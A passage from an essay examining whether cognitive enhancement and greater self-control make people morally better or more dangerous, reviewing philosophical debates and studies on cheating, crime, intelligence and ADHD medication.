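Sotos expects defences to lag behind. Unless people are already immune, doctors have to detect a new germ, identify it, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before it takes hold. Cleverer researchers could speed up several of these steps, but making billions of doses also requires factories. Defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, though some defences work against many kinds. Bostrom recommends better air filtration and disease monitoring, for example, neither of which depends on knowing which germ an attacker will choose.

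Finally, the calculations assume that people's values stay the same. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed list of people, because totalitarian governments and ideologies add to it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how common this is. But if he is right, a government that responded to more capable citizens with oppressive surveillance could stop some attacks while making more people want to carry them out.

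Greater capacity might also change people's values directly. With a million capable people, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to about 10% if thinking more clearly led nine out of ten would-be destroyers to give up the idea. If thinking more clearly doubled their number instead, the risk would rise to 86%.

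## Whether better reasoning improves the values themselves

Marta might give up the fraud if she thought more clearly. Suppose she robs the old man because she believes that he has plenty of other money and that his children, who never visit, will only waste what he leaves them. If both beliefs are false, and she would stop if she learned that, better reasoning might protect the money in his account.

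The argument that enhancement makes the world more dangerous assumes that better reasoning rarely improves people's values. It relies on separability, the idea that someone can raise people's capacities without changing their values, and vice versa. Several philosophers and psychologists think this idea is false.

### Prejudices that rest on mistakes

Harris takes racism as his example. Douglas had suggested using drugs to weaken racial aversion. Harris replies that this aversion probably rests on false beliefs about a group, or on a failure to see what is wrong with generalising recklessly from a few cases, rather than being a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. He thinks education and logic can correct both, perhaps with help from cognitive enhancement. In his view, education, public disapproval, growing knowledge and legislation have dramatically reduced racism over the past hundred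 years, and he concludes that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement.

Two of those four causes, disapproval and legislation, can work without improving anyone's reasoning. A landlord who accepts black tenants because he fears a fine may believe what he believed before. This doesn't worry Harris much, because he thinks the main problem is racist behaviour rather than racist belief. But the historical decline is therefore weaker evidence for cognitive enhancement than he suggests.

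Douglas answers that some racial aversion doesn't depend on false beliefs. He cites psychological research which found that implicit bias, an ingrained reaction of fear or disgust towards people of another race, can be strong in people who hold few negative stereotypes. He also uses the spider comparison against Harris. Some people fear spiders partly because they wrongly believe them to be poisonous, yet therapists can reduce the fear without correcting the belief, by exposing them to increasingly spider-like things. So even an aversion that began with a mistake may be removable without an argument.

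A further difficulty is that, even when Harris is right about the cause, correcting a false belief can improve how someone acts without changing what he values. A father might keep his children away from the immigrant family next door because he believes the family carries a disease. When he learns that it doesn't, he lets the children play together. He is now a much better neighbour, but his ultimate concern is still his children's health, which he now pursues with better information, as the amplification claim predicts.

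Harris's argument therefore works better against the claim that enhancement raises the total risk of harm. If many people who do harm are like this father, clearer thinking will make them less harmful without changing their values. It would do the same for Marta if she cares about not ruining a poor man and has only misjudged how much money he has. If she doesn't care whether she ruins him, she has no false belief for clearer thinking to correct.

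### Does wisdom exclude wickedness?

In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue that cognitive and moral enhancement are not distinct aims. They hold that an enhancement is cognitive because it aims at cognitive flourishing, much as an attitude is a belief because it aims at truth. They think Persson and Savulescu wrongly equate cognitive flourishing with having as much knowledge as possible. Their counterexample is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can hardly make everyday decisions or follow a conversation. He knows more facts than most people, but he is not flourishing cognitively.

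Derek lacks wisdom, which many philosophers consider the highest cognitive good. Carter and Gordon add that wisdom is incompatible with wickedness. They quote the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb, who does not accept this himself but says that every other writer on wisdom he knows of does, at least tacitly. If Carter and Gordon are right, anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement in the full sense also aims to make people morally better, and success would make enhancement less risky than Persson and Savulescu fear.

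This shows at most that "cognitive enhancement" is the wrong name for a pill that improves Marta's memory. Persson and Savulescu could drop the name and worry about memory pills instead. For the same reason, Aristotle's claim that only good people have practical wisdom did not protect the widower.

Another of Carter and Gordon's examples casts doubt on whether wisdom excludes wickedness in the sense they need. Matilda asks a popular columnist how to live well and accepts a long list of advice without asking why any of it is true. They say she gains practical wisdom, since she now knows how to live well, though she still lacks deep understanding. But Marta could memorise the same list and go on robbing the old man. Carter and Gordon themselves accept that knowing how to live well doesn't guarantee living well.

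They also argue that improving people morally involves improving their cognition. The altruism and sense of justice that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen involve emotions like compassion, gratitude and anger. Many philosophers think such emotions contain judgments. Martha Nussbaum goes furthest and holds that being angry with someone *is* judging that they have wronged you. If so, nobody can improve people's moral emotions without improving some of their judgments.

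That seems right on most theories of emotion, but it supports only half of what Carter and Gordon want to show. Even if compassion requires judging that someone is suffering, a person can be good at noticing suffering without being compassionate. Marta has to notice when the old man is lonely to exploit his loneliness, so an enhancer could improve her judgment without making her kinder.

Carter and Gordon don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make people moral. They propose that we stop sorting enhancements into cognitive and moral ones and instead ask what trait each one improves, what else it changes, whether it leads people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. Persson and Savulescu could accept all of this and still worry about enhancements that make destructive technology more likely.

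### Sleep, attention and honesty

Pavarini and colleagues use experiments to argue against separability. They report that sleep-deprived people cheated more in a trivia test, misbehaved more at work, wasted more time online and showed more negative implicit attitudes towards social groups than rested people did. Other researchers found that people behaved unethically more often in the afternoon than in the morning, when they are usually better rested.

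A second group of studies concerns attention. In one experiment, participants who had just done a Stroop test with mismatched words and colours cheated more in an economic game than those who had done an easier version. In similar experiments, people gave less to charity and were less willing to help the victims of a tragedy after doing tasks designed to tire their mental control. These studies are the weakest part of the review, because two large replication projects, in 2016 and 2021, found almost no sign that a short demanding task reduces people's self-control.

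Pavarini and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who had practised meditation to focus and calm the mind, without moral instruction, were more likely than others to give up a seat to a stranger in pain. Ahlskog cites two experiments of this kind, one with eight weeks of teaching and one with three weeks of app-based training. He suggests that meditation works by weakening people's sense of self, which would mean it changes their self-interest rather than their attention, but the experiments fit either explanation.

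The findings about sleep are evidence that attention and alertness affect moral behaviour, but most of them don't show that alert people have better values. Someone who cheats in a quiz after a sleepless night probably disapproves of cheating, and would have acted on that disapproval if she had slept. Sleep would have helped her live by the values she already holds. A rested fraudster would presumably make fewer mistakes too. The finding about attitudes to social groups is harder to explain in this way, since it suggests that tiredness changes how people regard others and not only how well they control themselves.

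The review contains better evidence that moral feelings affect capacities. Participants who recalled feeling grateful were almost twice as likely to show self-control in a later test of patience as participants put in a happy or neutral mood. Young children who helped and shared more did better at school as teenagers, even after the researchers controlled for their early school results. If these effects are real, making Marta more grateful to the old man might also make her more patient. That would undermine the second half of separability, that values can change without raising capacities, but it wouldn't make her training safer.

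Pavarini and colleagues don't claim that cognitive enhancement necessarily improves conduct, and they point out that exceptionally gifted people sometimes commit serious wrongs.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Persson and Savulescu never denied that enlightenment helps against racism, but they reply to Harris that it isn't enough, because realising that racism is false does not "wash away all xenophobic reactions". They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade that gives way when resources become scarce, and mention the mass killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They also argue that Harris can't explain weakness of will. People who fail to do what they know to be right already have the knowledge, so more of it is unlikely to help.

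In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu respond to a later book in which Harris goes further and calls the enhancement of sympathy "ethically otiose", or morally superfluous. Harris says that someone who feels little for the global poor needs only to know what is right and that one ought to do it, and that weakness of will calls for something like stiffening the sinews. Persson and Savulescu answer that this can only mean strengthening motivation, which is what they mean by moral enhancement. They add that people towards the psychopathic end of the spectrum may understand perfectly well that they ought to help someone but apparently feel no sympathy.

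Harris replies in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that being good means choosing on the basis of evidence and argument, not simply being well motivated. Persson and Savulescu can agree, since they too want moral reasoning to accompany motivation. Both sides therefore accept that sympathy is a poor guide without judgment, but they disagree about whether judgment is enough on its own. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument, because if a psychopath can know that he ought to help and still not care, knowledge is not sufficient.

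But an insufficient remedy may still help a great deal, just as vaccines prevent many deaths without protecting everyone who receives them. If better reasoning removed false beliefs and left only some xenophobia, people might do much less harm. Even the example of Rwanda suggests that beliefs matter, since radio broadcasters there encouraged the killing by telling Hutu listeners that the Tutsi were planning to attack them. Listeners who were better at questioning what they heard might have been harder to recruit, whatever they felt about their neighbours.

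The psychopathy example supports only the conclusion that better reasoning won't morally improve people who already know that fraud is wrong and don't care, and it may make them better at fraud. How much good better reasoning does across a population therefore depends on how many harmful people are mistaken about what is wrong and how many are indifferent to it. Neither Harris nor Persson and Savulescu estimate these numbers.

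### Could a perfect reasoner want to torture people?

So far the argument has concerned ordinary people, who have many mistakes to correct. Philosophers also disagree about whether bad values would survive if a person corrected every mistake.

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has used reasoning to make her desires coherent. Smith holds that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. His evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Disputes over slavery and women's rights once looked hopeless, and argument helped to settle them in many places. If Smith is right, Marta's wish to rob the old man depends on some mistake, even if finding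 it would take a better mind than anyone could have.

In 1999 Allan Gibbard described a character who seems to refute this. His ideally coherent Caligula, named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts right, his desires are consistent, and he reasons without error, so it is hard to say what further thought would correct. Smith could insist that Caligula must be irrational somewhere, but unless he can point to the mistake, he is assuming the convergence he needs to prove.

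In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street argues that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. She accepts that a coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture, though most people would like to say he has a reason to stop even if he can't see it. She argues that her conclusion sounds worse than it is because we tend to picture an ordinary cruel man. Such a man also cares about other things, such as love or the good opinion of friends, and his cruelty usually conflicts with some of them. A Caligula with no such conflict would be very unlike any human being we have met, and other people would still have every reason to lock him up.

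Enhancement policy has to deal with people who are not fully rational or coherent, whether or not such a Caligula is possible.

 

For them, more coherence can make their values better or worse. If Marta wants the money but has grown fond of the old man, she could resolve the conflict by dropping the fraud or by talking herself out of the fondness. Smith's view implies that she would reach the right values if she reasoned for long enough, but not that every step would be an improvement, and no drug or course will take her more than a few steps.

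### Are more intelligent people kinder?

Findings on intelligence and helpfulness are mixed. Ahlskog points to a 1985 study by Bar-Tal and colleagues in which more intelligent participants gave better help but not more of it, which could mean they were more competent rather than more caring.

Some other evidence is more favourable. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (2023) lists studies in which intelligent people were more trusting, more generous in economic games and more active in voluntary work. In one of them, people with greater verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, even after the researchers allowed for income, wealth, education, health and personality. The possible association described in the paper's title also complicates the hopeful results about meditation.

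The same paper cites a meta-analysis of experiments at American colleges. For every extra 100 points in a college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test, students cooperated 5–8% more in repeated prisoner's dilemma games. Colleges with high scores differ in many ways besides intelligence, so a more informative experiment would group students from a single university by intelligence.

### Cooperation in repeated games

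In the main experiments of *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test and returned two days later to play repeated games against others with similar scores. The experimenters didn't tell them how the groups were formed, and hardly anyone guessed. According to the 2017 working paper of the same title, 792 people took part across all the experiments.

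In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately chose to cooperate or defect. They earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

Defecting always earns more in a single round, but it can lower a player's total over a long match. Two players who keep cooperating can expect 192 points each. A player who defects at once, against a partner who then defects for the rest of the match, can expect only 125. Trying cooperation also risks little. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then gives up can expect 87 points, compared with 100 for defecting from the start. With these payoffs, trying cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of meeting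 a cooperative partner is above about 16%.

The two groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over more matches, the rate in the high-scoring group climbed to between 80% and 90%, while the low-scoring group stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap came from players in the low-scoring group who defected just after both sides had cooperated. This gained them two points but often lost them their partner's trust. Proto and colleagues compare this to a lapse in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. In a game where breaking off cooperation brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well.

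Several details suggest that the more intelligent players cooperated more because they were better at earning points, rather than because they cared more about their partners. When the experimenters shortened the matches by lowering the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. In these matches, cooperation is worth trying only if the chance of a cooperative partner is above about 38%. People who cooperated out of kindness would have had less reason to stop. The more intelligent players were also at least as quick to punish a defection. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

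The pattern was different when the experimenters sorted people by agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference later faded. This is what one would expect if agreeable people start out kinder and intelligent people learn which choices earn them more.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, separated the effects of reasoning ability and generosity more directly. They divided 162 Spanish students into four groups by their scores on a reasoning test and by how much of €10 they gave to a stranger. The students then played ten single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, followed by three ten-round matches, each with one partner. Students who reasoned well cooperated less than the others in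 the single rounds, where a partner could not retaliate, but more in the first long match. In later matches, experience mattered more than either trait.

This reversal suggests that better reasoning helps people see when kindness benefits them, rather than simply making them kinder. Their partners still benefit, and a society whose members often deal with each other again may benefit a great deal. But the old man is worse off than a partner in these games, because only Marta knows which visit will be the last. Until then, her best strategy is to be patient and honest in small things, which is also how the helpful Marta would treat him.

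More intelligent players don't always benefit the people they play with. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found more cooperation overall when people of different abilities played together than when the experimenters separated them. Mixing helped the less intelligent players and hurt the more intelligent ones. But in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned each other's scores, because the more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In a second game, both players gained by coordinating but each preferred a different way to coordinate. When the stakes were fairly equal, the more intelligent players who knew the scores tried to force their preferred outcome.

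## Self-control in studies of cheating and crime

More self-control made the swindling Marta more dangerous because her fraud took months of patience. Most people who cheat or break the law do something much simpler, like lying for a few cents in an experiment or hitting someone after an argument. In studies of crime, people with more self-control usually behave better. Experiments on cheating give more mixed results, and researchers know least about planned crimes like Marta's.

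### Lying for a few cents

Psychologists disagree about whether honesty requires cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response. On the "will" view, people's first impulse is to cheat when they would gain from it, and they need control to stay honest, so strengthening control would make them more honest. On the "grace" view, people are honest without trying and need control to lie, so strengthening it would make them more willing to lie.

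In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) tested these views by having 40 people play a game in a brain scanner. In each round, a player looked at two cartoon pictures for six seconds and then said whether she had spotted all three differences between them. She earned 5, 20 or 40 cents for saying yes and usually didn't have to point out the differences. But many pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who said yes to those was cheating. The players thought the study was about how shoppers find products, and none guessed its real purpose.

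On average, players cheated on 26% of their chances, but the rate varied widely. Seven of the 40 cheated only once or twice, while two cheated on all but one or two of their chances. Players cheated more when the lie was smaller, on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of those with one. The size of the reward did not affect how often they cheated.

The brain scans supported both views, but for different people. When the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps people hold back a response, was more active during a round, frequent cheaters were less likely to cheat in that round and mostly honest players were more likely to. Speer and colleagues conclude that control overrides a person's "moral default", meaning whatever that person usually does.

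This seems to count against the amplification claim. If control amplified the aims of cheats, they should have used it to cheat, but they seem to have used it to be honest. More control might then make people more alike, with cheats cheating less and honest people cheating more.

But a default is a habit, and a person can override a habit to pursue an aim. Marta's default on Sundays was to stay in bed, and she became a better swindler by overriding it. Similarly, a player who cheats often may disapprove of cheating and occasionally use control to live up to her standards. Speer and colleagues suggest that cheats sometimes hold back to keep a good opinion of themselves. If so, these players were using control for something they cared about. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers inferred each player's default from how often she cheated, not from what she valued. They also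 measured how active a brain region was in a given round, which isn't the same as how much self-control the person has.

In a commentary, Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, asked whether a cheat who tells the truth uses the same kind of control as an honest person who cheats. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, examined this question in the same 40 people. They trained a computer program to tell the two apart from patterns of activity in the same region, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. One explanation is that this region responds differently depending on whether people are following a moral rule or breaking it. Another is that cheats have to suppress a wish for money to tell the truth, while honest people have to suppress a wish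 to think well of themselves to cheat.

If the first explanation were correct, an enhancer might hope to strengthen control only when it supports honesty. But 40 people are weak evidence for that hope, and the "cheaters" among them weren't all very dishonest. The researchers divided the players at ten lies out of 72 chances, so someone who lied eleven times and told the truth 61 times could count as a cheater. That player would have passed up most of the extra €27 or so she could have made by always cheating.

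Brain regions can be active for many reasons, so activity in a "control" region doesn't prove that people are controlling themselves. To address this, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*, used the colour-naming Stroop test to identify an electrical brain signal of control, then looked for that signal in a cheating task. The signal was again associated with honesty in cheats and with cheating in honest people, which makes the original finding more credible.

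None of these studies changed anyone's self-control. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, came closer by putting people under stress, which impairs control. In their study, 120 students played the spot-the-difference game twice. In between, a random half held a hand in ice-cold water and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17 while an unfriendly experimenter corrected their mistakes. The others held a hand in lukewarm water and counted to 25.

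Stress made the frequent cheats cheat more and the honest students slightly more honest. The published estimates imply that stress roughly doubled the odds of cheating for someone one standard deviation more dishonest than average, and cut them by about a quarter for someone one standard deviation more honest. This fits the idea that self-control overrides people's habits and that stress weakens it. But stress also makes immediate rewards more tempting, so weaker self-control may not be the whole reason. The result also doesn't show that raising self-control above its normal level would have the opposite effect.

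### When lying takes some thought

Cheating at spot-the-difference only takes pressing a button, so a player can't cheat more skilfully by concentrating harder. Other lies require more thought. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) asked people to roll a die in private and report the number while remembering a string of letters. Higher reported numbers earned more money, and nobody could check the rolls. Honest reports would average about 3.5.

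In the first experiment, with 40 people, the average report was above 3.5 but fell as the strings grew from two letters to eight. The same thing happened in the second, with 46 people and strings of up to eleven letters. In the third, with 66 people, longer strings had no overall effect, but they seemed to reduce lying when people could gain money and increase it when people could avoid losing money.

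The effect may come mostly from people who lied a lot. When Reis and colleagues left these people out, along with a few who had reported oddly low numbers, none of the three experiments showed a significant effect. In two of them, though, the effect stayed about the same size, so the smaller samples may explain why it wasn't significant.

This doesn't fit well with the idea of a moral default. If frequent liars need control to be honest, keeping their minds busy should make them lie more, as stress did in the other game. A possible explanation is that lying about a die takes more work. The liar has to ignore the number in front of her, choose a better one and perhaps avoid claiming too many sixes. The letters may have left her with less attention for this. If so, these people lied less because they had less capacity to do it, as the amplification claim predicts.

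A much larger experiment found no sign that self-control matters in either direction. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, had 764 people in China roll dice on their phones and report the first number for money. Half had only 13 seconds to finish, which should have left less time for self-control. The researchers also told some participants that their winnings would come out of a pot they shared with another player. They expected hurried people to cheat more when no particular person would lose money and less when someone would. The time limit made no significant difference in either case.

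The time limit may have been too generous, since people without one took only about 14 seconds on average. Surprisingly, about 30% of people cheated when another player stood to lose, compared with 22% when nobody in particular did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot may have made the game feel like a contest. This result was only just statistically significant, and the other player didn't exist, which some people may have suspected. But it casts doubt on the idea that people hold back when they can picture their victim, as Marta can.

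Cheng and colleagues also found that people who said being moral was important to them cheated more when hurried, which is the opposite of what one would expect if honesty were their default. This was one of ten such interactions they tested without having planned to, so it may well be a fluke.

### Self-control in people with weak morals

Criminologists have studied more directly whether the effect of self-control depends on a person's morals. Much of this work tests situational action theory, which treats crime as breaking a moral rule that is also a law. *Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure* (Wikström, Mann and Hardie, 2018) describes a crime as a particular person's response to a particular setting. Something tempts or provokes the person, who sees certain options and chooses one. The person's own morals and the norms of the setting largely determine whether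 a crime is among those options.

Suppose two boys pass an unlocked bicycle. The first thinks stealing is very wrong, and taking the bicycle never occurs to him. He doesn't need self-control because he has no temptation to resist. The second thinks stealing is only a little wrong, and he considers taking it. Whether he does may depend on his self-control and on whether anyone is watching.

The theory therefore predicts that self-control matters mainly among people with weak moral rules, and several studies of adolescents have found this. Adolescents with strong morals seldom offend, however much self-control they have. Among those with weak morals, the more self-controlled ones offend less. If they were like Marta, we would expect the more self-controlled ones to offend more.

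One difficulty is that Wikström and colleagues define self-control as the ability to withstand external pressure to act against one's own morals. Self-control in this sense can support a crime, as it can on the standard conception. A gang member who sincerely believes he must answer every insult with his fists shows self-control if he hits a man who insulted him even though his girlfriend begs him to walk away. The theory therefore matches the amplification claim for people whose morals demand violence.

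The studies don't really test this, because few adolescents have such morals and because the questionnaires measure something else. For example, in *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence*, Treiber and Svensson (2026) asked adolescents whether they often act on the spur of the moment without thinking. Someone who says no may be good at keeping to his morals, or may just be cautious. They also measured morals by asking how wrong it is to hit someone who makes a rude comment, or to use force to take another young person's things. An adolescent with "weak" morals by this measure might think that hitting people is a little wrong, but he isn't devoted to hitting people as Marta is to getting the savings.

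Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's older general theory of crime, published in 1990, makes the question even harder to ask because, as Treiber and Svensson point out, it counts morality as part of self-control. A calm and patient swindler would then be a contradiction in terms, or would at least have to lack self-control in some other way.

Recent tests of situational action theory have given mixed results. Schön and Daseking (2024) surveyed 169 adolescents in Germany and Switzerland for *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing*. Those with less self-control reported breaking more rules. As the theory predicts, this link was strongest among those who expected to feel least bad about selfish choices such as stealing, and weaker but still present among those who expected to feel worst.

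Other measures of morality didn't show the same pattern. A general tendency to feel guilt or shame made no difference to the link between self-control and rule-breaking. The pattern also just missed statistical significance when adolescents reported what they did together with friends. Schön and Daseking had to exclude nearly half of the 323 participants, mostly because they hadn't finished the questionnaires. They also cite earlier research that didn't find the pattern for drug use, and conclude that it depends on the kind of rule-breaking measured.

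Treiber and Svensson compared 704 adolescents in Peterborough, England, with 514 in Malmö, Sweden, all aged 15 or 16. In the previous year, 23% of the English adolescents had hit someone or beaten them up, compared with 8% of the Swedish ones. Yet the two groups had almost the same self-control. The English adolescents saw less wrong with violence, got drunk more often, and spent more time hanging around with friends who broke rules. Once Treiber and Svensson allowed for these differences, which city the adolescents lived in no longer predicted violence. So groups with similar self-control can behave very differently because of their values and surroundings.

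Self-control did make a difference among the heavy drinkers. For adolescents who had been drunk at least eleven times that year, each extra point on a 24-point scale of poor self-control was associated with a chance of violence about three percentage points higher. For those who had never been drunk, self-control made almost no difference after Treiber and Svensson accounted for morals and surroundings. They think alcohol further weakens self-control that is already poor, which is plausible, though their data don't show whether anyone was drunk during a fight.

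The theory treats morality and self-control as having different origins. *Cumulative Risk as a Marker of Social Context* traces morality to moral education and self-control to "cognitive nurturing". But Wikström and colleagues, who followed about 700 young people in Peterborough and recorded where they were hour by hour, treated the two together as "crime propensity". They found that reducing this propensity should prevent much more crime than keeping young people out of risky places, which doesn't show how much an enhancer could achieve by improving self-control without changing morals.

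These studies give good reason to expect that more self-control would prevent many fights and thefts among teenagers. They provide much less evidence about crimes that take months to carry out, which hardly any 15-year-old commits.

### Are fraudsters conscientious?

Embezzlers and other white-collar offenders are a better test, because many of them have to plan ahead, keep false records and behave normally at work for years. In *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime*, Blickle and colleagues (2006) compared 76 white-collar offenders in German prisons with 150 managers. The offenders tended to be more conscientious (organised, hard-working and dependable), even after the researchers allowed for people's tendency to describe themselves flatteringly.

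The same offenders also tended to have less self-control, and to be more narcissistic and keener on pleasure. Someone can keep careful accounts and still be unable to resist buying an expensive car. Marta's training improved both her planning and her self-control, and these may have different effects on crime. Perhaps being organised helps people commit fraud, while self-control keeps them from starting.

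Other research contradicts the finding about conscientiousness. *Personality, Integrity, and White Collar Crime* (Collins and Schmidt, 1993) compared 365 white-collar offenders in American federal prisons with 344 people in positions of authority. The offenders came out as less responsible, less dependable and more inclined to disregard rules. A 2010 review of 16 studies of white-collar offenders is also evidence against the idea that fraudsters are conscientious.

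Collins and Schmidt studied many more people than Blickle and colleagues did, so their result deserves more weight. But tests of responsibility and integrity partly measure values. Someone who has no respect for rules will get a low score even if she has never missed a deadline. Collins and Schmidt called what the offenders lacked "social conscientiousness", and a person could lack it while being very well organised. Their study is good evidence that fraudsters care less about rules, but weaker evidence that they are bad at planning.

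### The ones who got away

All these offenders were in prison, and careful criminals are presumably less likely to end up there. Suppose 200 careful accountants and 100 careless ones embezzle money, and the police catch 20 of the careful ones and 50 of the careless ones. A psychologist who studies only the prisoners will see five careless embezzlers for every two careful ones, and may wrongly conclude that most embezzlers are careless, when two thirds of them are careful. The careful ones may also have stolen more, since they had longer to do it.

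This bias makes the German result more interesting, because it should have made the prisoners look less conscientious than fraudsters in general. The bias also weakens the evidence on the other side. Some of the managers classed as law-abiding in these comparisons may have been uncaught fraudsters.

Surveys like those in Peterborough and Malmö partly avoid the problem by asking people about offences the police may not know about, though a careful offender may hide these from researchers too. The cheating experiments avoid it more fully because researchers can detect lies that the players think are secret, but the lies they study are very small.

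Some researchers have instead looked for offenders outside prison. Psychopathic people are typically callous, manipulative and remorseless, and many are impulsive. Researchers sometimes call psychopathic people without convictions "successful". In *Volume Reduction in Prefrontal Gray Matter in Unsuccessful Criminal Psychopaths*, Yang and colleagues (2005) scanned the brains of 16 psychopathic people with convictions, 13 without and 23 other people for comparison. The convicted group had about 22% less grey matter than the comparison group in the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and restraint. The unconvicted group showed no such reduction.

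These results are tentative evidence that self-control lets psychopathic people get away with their crimes. The groups were small, and the volume of a brain region is only a rough guide to what someone can do with it. Head injuries or years of heavy drinking might have both shrunk the region and led to arrests.

Even if the unconvicted group did have more self-control, their clean records don't show how they used it. They may have committed fewer crimes, which would have protected other people, or they may have committed just as many and hidden them better, which would have protected only themselves.

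Psychopathic people may not need much self-control to lie. Abe describes an earlier study of imprisoned offenders in which those with stronger psychopathic traits were quicker to decide to cheat, and showed less activity in a brain region that detects conflict. They seem to have had few scruples to overcome. If Marta is like them, she can lie to the old man without effort but needs self-control to get out of bed on Sundays.

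## What drugs, therapy and training did to offending

Some studies have followed people given a drug, a course or a therapy that should have improved their capacities, rather than comparing people who already differ in self-control. In studies in Sweden, Chicago and Liberia, their offending mostly fell. At a Canadian hospital, however, psychopathic men who had been through an intensive treatment programme committed more violence than similar men who hadn't.

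### Stimulants and crime in Sweden

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) find it hard to concentrate and often act on impulse. Stimulants such as methylphenidate reduce these symptoms in many patients. Taking them involves no moral instruction, so it is probably the nearest thing to a test of capacity enhancement on its own.

*Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (Lichtenstein et al., 2012) used Swedish registers to follow 25,656 people with ADHD from 2006 to 2009. When men were taking medication, their crime rate was 32% lower than when the same men weren't (95% confidence interval 27–37%). For women, it was 41% lower (30–50%).

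Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations that depend on lasting differences, such as a bad childhood or a cautious temperament, but not explanations that depend on changes in a person's life. A man whose girlfriend leaves him may start drinking, stop collecting his prescriptions and get into a fight, all in the same month. Missing his medication would then look like the cause of the fight, even if the drinking caused it.

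*ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, a newer Swedish study, covers 148,581 people with a new ADHD diagnosis. The researchers compared those who started medication within three months with those who didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between them. Over the next two years, the rate of first offences was 13% lower (10–17%) among those who started, or about 11 fewer for every 1,000 people followed for a year. The effect may be smaller partly because some people who start medication soon stop.

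Those who started medication also had 12% fewer transport accidents. Hardly anyone wants to crash a car, so a drug that prevents crashes and crimes to about the same extent is probably helping people pay attention and think before they act, rather than giving them better values. Alternatively, careful people may be more likely to start treatment. That could also explain the result in *Criminal convictions in males and females diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, which found that the extra risk of conviction among people with ADHD was higher when it excluded everyone who had taken medication.

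Randomised trials would help, but there are very few. *A Remedy for Crime?*, a review of ADHD medication in prisons, covers three randomised trials and two follow-ups of one of them. Only one of the five papers reported reoffending, and it followed 25 people. In another of the trials, Asherson and colleagues gave 200 young men in British prisons either methylphenidate or a placebo for eight weeks, and the drug didn't even reduce their ADHD symptoms more than the placebo did. The results from the Swedish registers may therefore not carry over to prisoners.

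Registers also miss undetected crimes, so a burglar whose record improves may only have become more careful. This probably explains little of the Swedish result, since many offences by young people with ADHD involve no planning. But the amplification claim predicts that a patient like Marta would become more careful in this way.

### An extra second in Chicago

In one of the first exercises in Becoming a Man, a programme for teenage boys in Chicago, the group leader gives a ball to one boy in each pair and tells the other that he has 30 seconds to get it. Almost all of them try to take it by force. The leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boys who had been holding the balls usually say they would have handed them over.

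Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, argue that boys in poor neighbourhoods learn to hit back automatically because a boy who gives up his phone without a fight may become a regular target. The same habit gets them into trouble when a teacher tells them to sit down and they treat it as a challenge. The programme they studied teaches boys to notice that they are angry, slow down and work out what sort of situation they are in. It doesn't tell them never to fight, which might be dangerous advice on their streets.

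In the first experiment, in 2009–10, the researchers randomly offered some of 2,740 boys in 18 schools weekly sessions, after-school sports with similar content, or both. About half of the boys with an offer took part, and they attended 13 sessions on average. Taking part reduced arrests for violent crime that year by about 8 per 100 boys, or 44%. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, though, chance alone could have produced such a result about one time in six. They found no significant difference the following year.

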